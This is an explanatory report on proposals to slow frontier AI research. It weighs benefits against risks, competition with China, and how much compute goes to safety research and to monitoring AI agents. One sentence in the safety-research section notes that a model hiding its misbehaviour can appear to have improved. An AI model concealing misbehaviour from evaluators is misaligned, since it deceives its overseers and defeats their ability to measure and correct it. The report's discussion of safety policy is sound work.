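Slower progress could delay cures and slow economic growth. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He rejects a full pause and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Supporters of limits reply that people would still benefit from the AI that already exists. If a company cut R&D from 60 to 15 per cent of its compute, the share left for customers, safety work and other uses would rise from 40 to 85 per cent. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, even AI frozen at its present abilities would, over the next 20 years, change the world as much as the internet did. But existing models may be unable to find some cures that better ones could.

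Competition with China is harder to answer. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which a slowdown in research wouldn't remove. That advantage would matter most if progress depends on hardware. If existing hardware is enough, China might still set off an intelligence explosion with a ninth of the compute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect American limits to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

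Those effects might protect a slowdown of about a year, but probably not a much longer one. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland therefore wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China.

### Compute for safety work

Safety researchers also need chips to run experiments, and companies need them to monitor their AI agents. Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6 per cent of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026. If R&D still accounted for 60 per cent of the company's compute, and it was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute in total, safety work would cost about $1.4 billion a year. Monitoring agents takes additional compute, which OpenAI estimates at about a fifth of what the agents themselves use for inference.

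On those figures, Anthropic's safety work used less than 4 per cent of the company's chips. A 15 per cent cap on capabilities research could free about 12 times as much compute as safety research was using. Most of the freed compute would probably go to customers unless the rules required otherwise. SB 27 would let a California agency set a minimum for safety from July 2027.

More chips would help safety research only if researchers had useful experiments to run. Automated researchers could do some of the work, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. For example, a model that hides its misbehaviour can appear to have improved.

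*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare two sources of extra compute for safety research. Taking compute from capability research delays new capabilities and so gives safety researchers more time, whereas taking it from customers doesn't change when those capabilities arrive. In one set of simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent with development at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, with most of the extra work done early, lowers it to 51 per cent. The same change lowers a 25 per cent chance to 14 per cent. Also cutting capability research reduces the chance by at most one more percentage point.

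This seems to suggest that companies could gain most of the available safety without slowing down. But Gan's regulator has to meet a deadline for every advance in capability, which rules out long delays from the start. The size of the benefit also depends on assumptions about how much extra compute helps safety researchers learn, which nobody has measured well.
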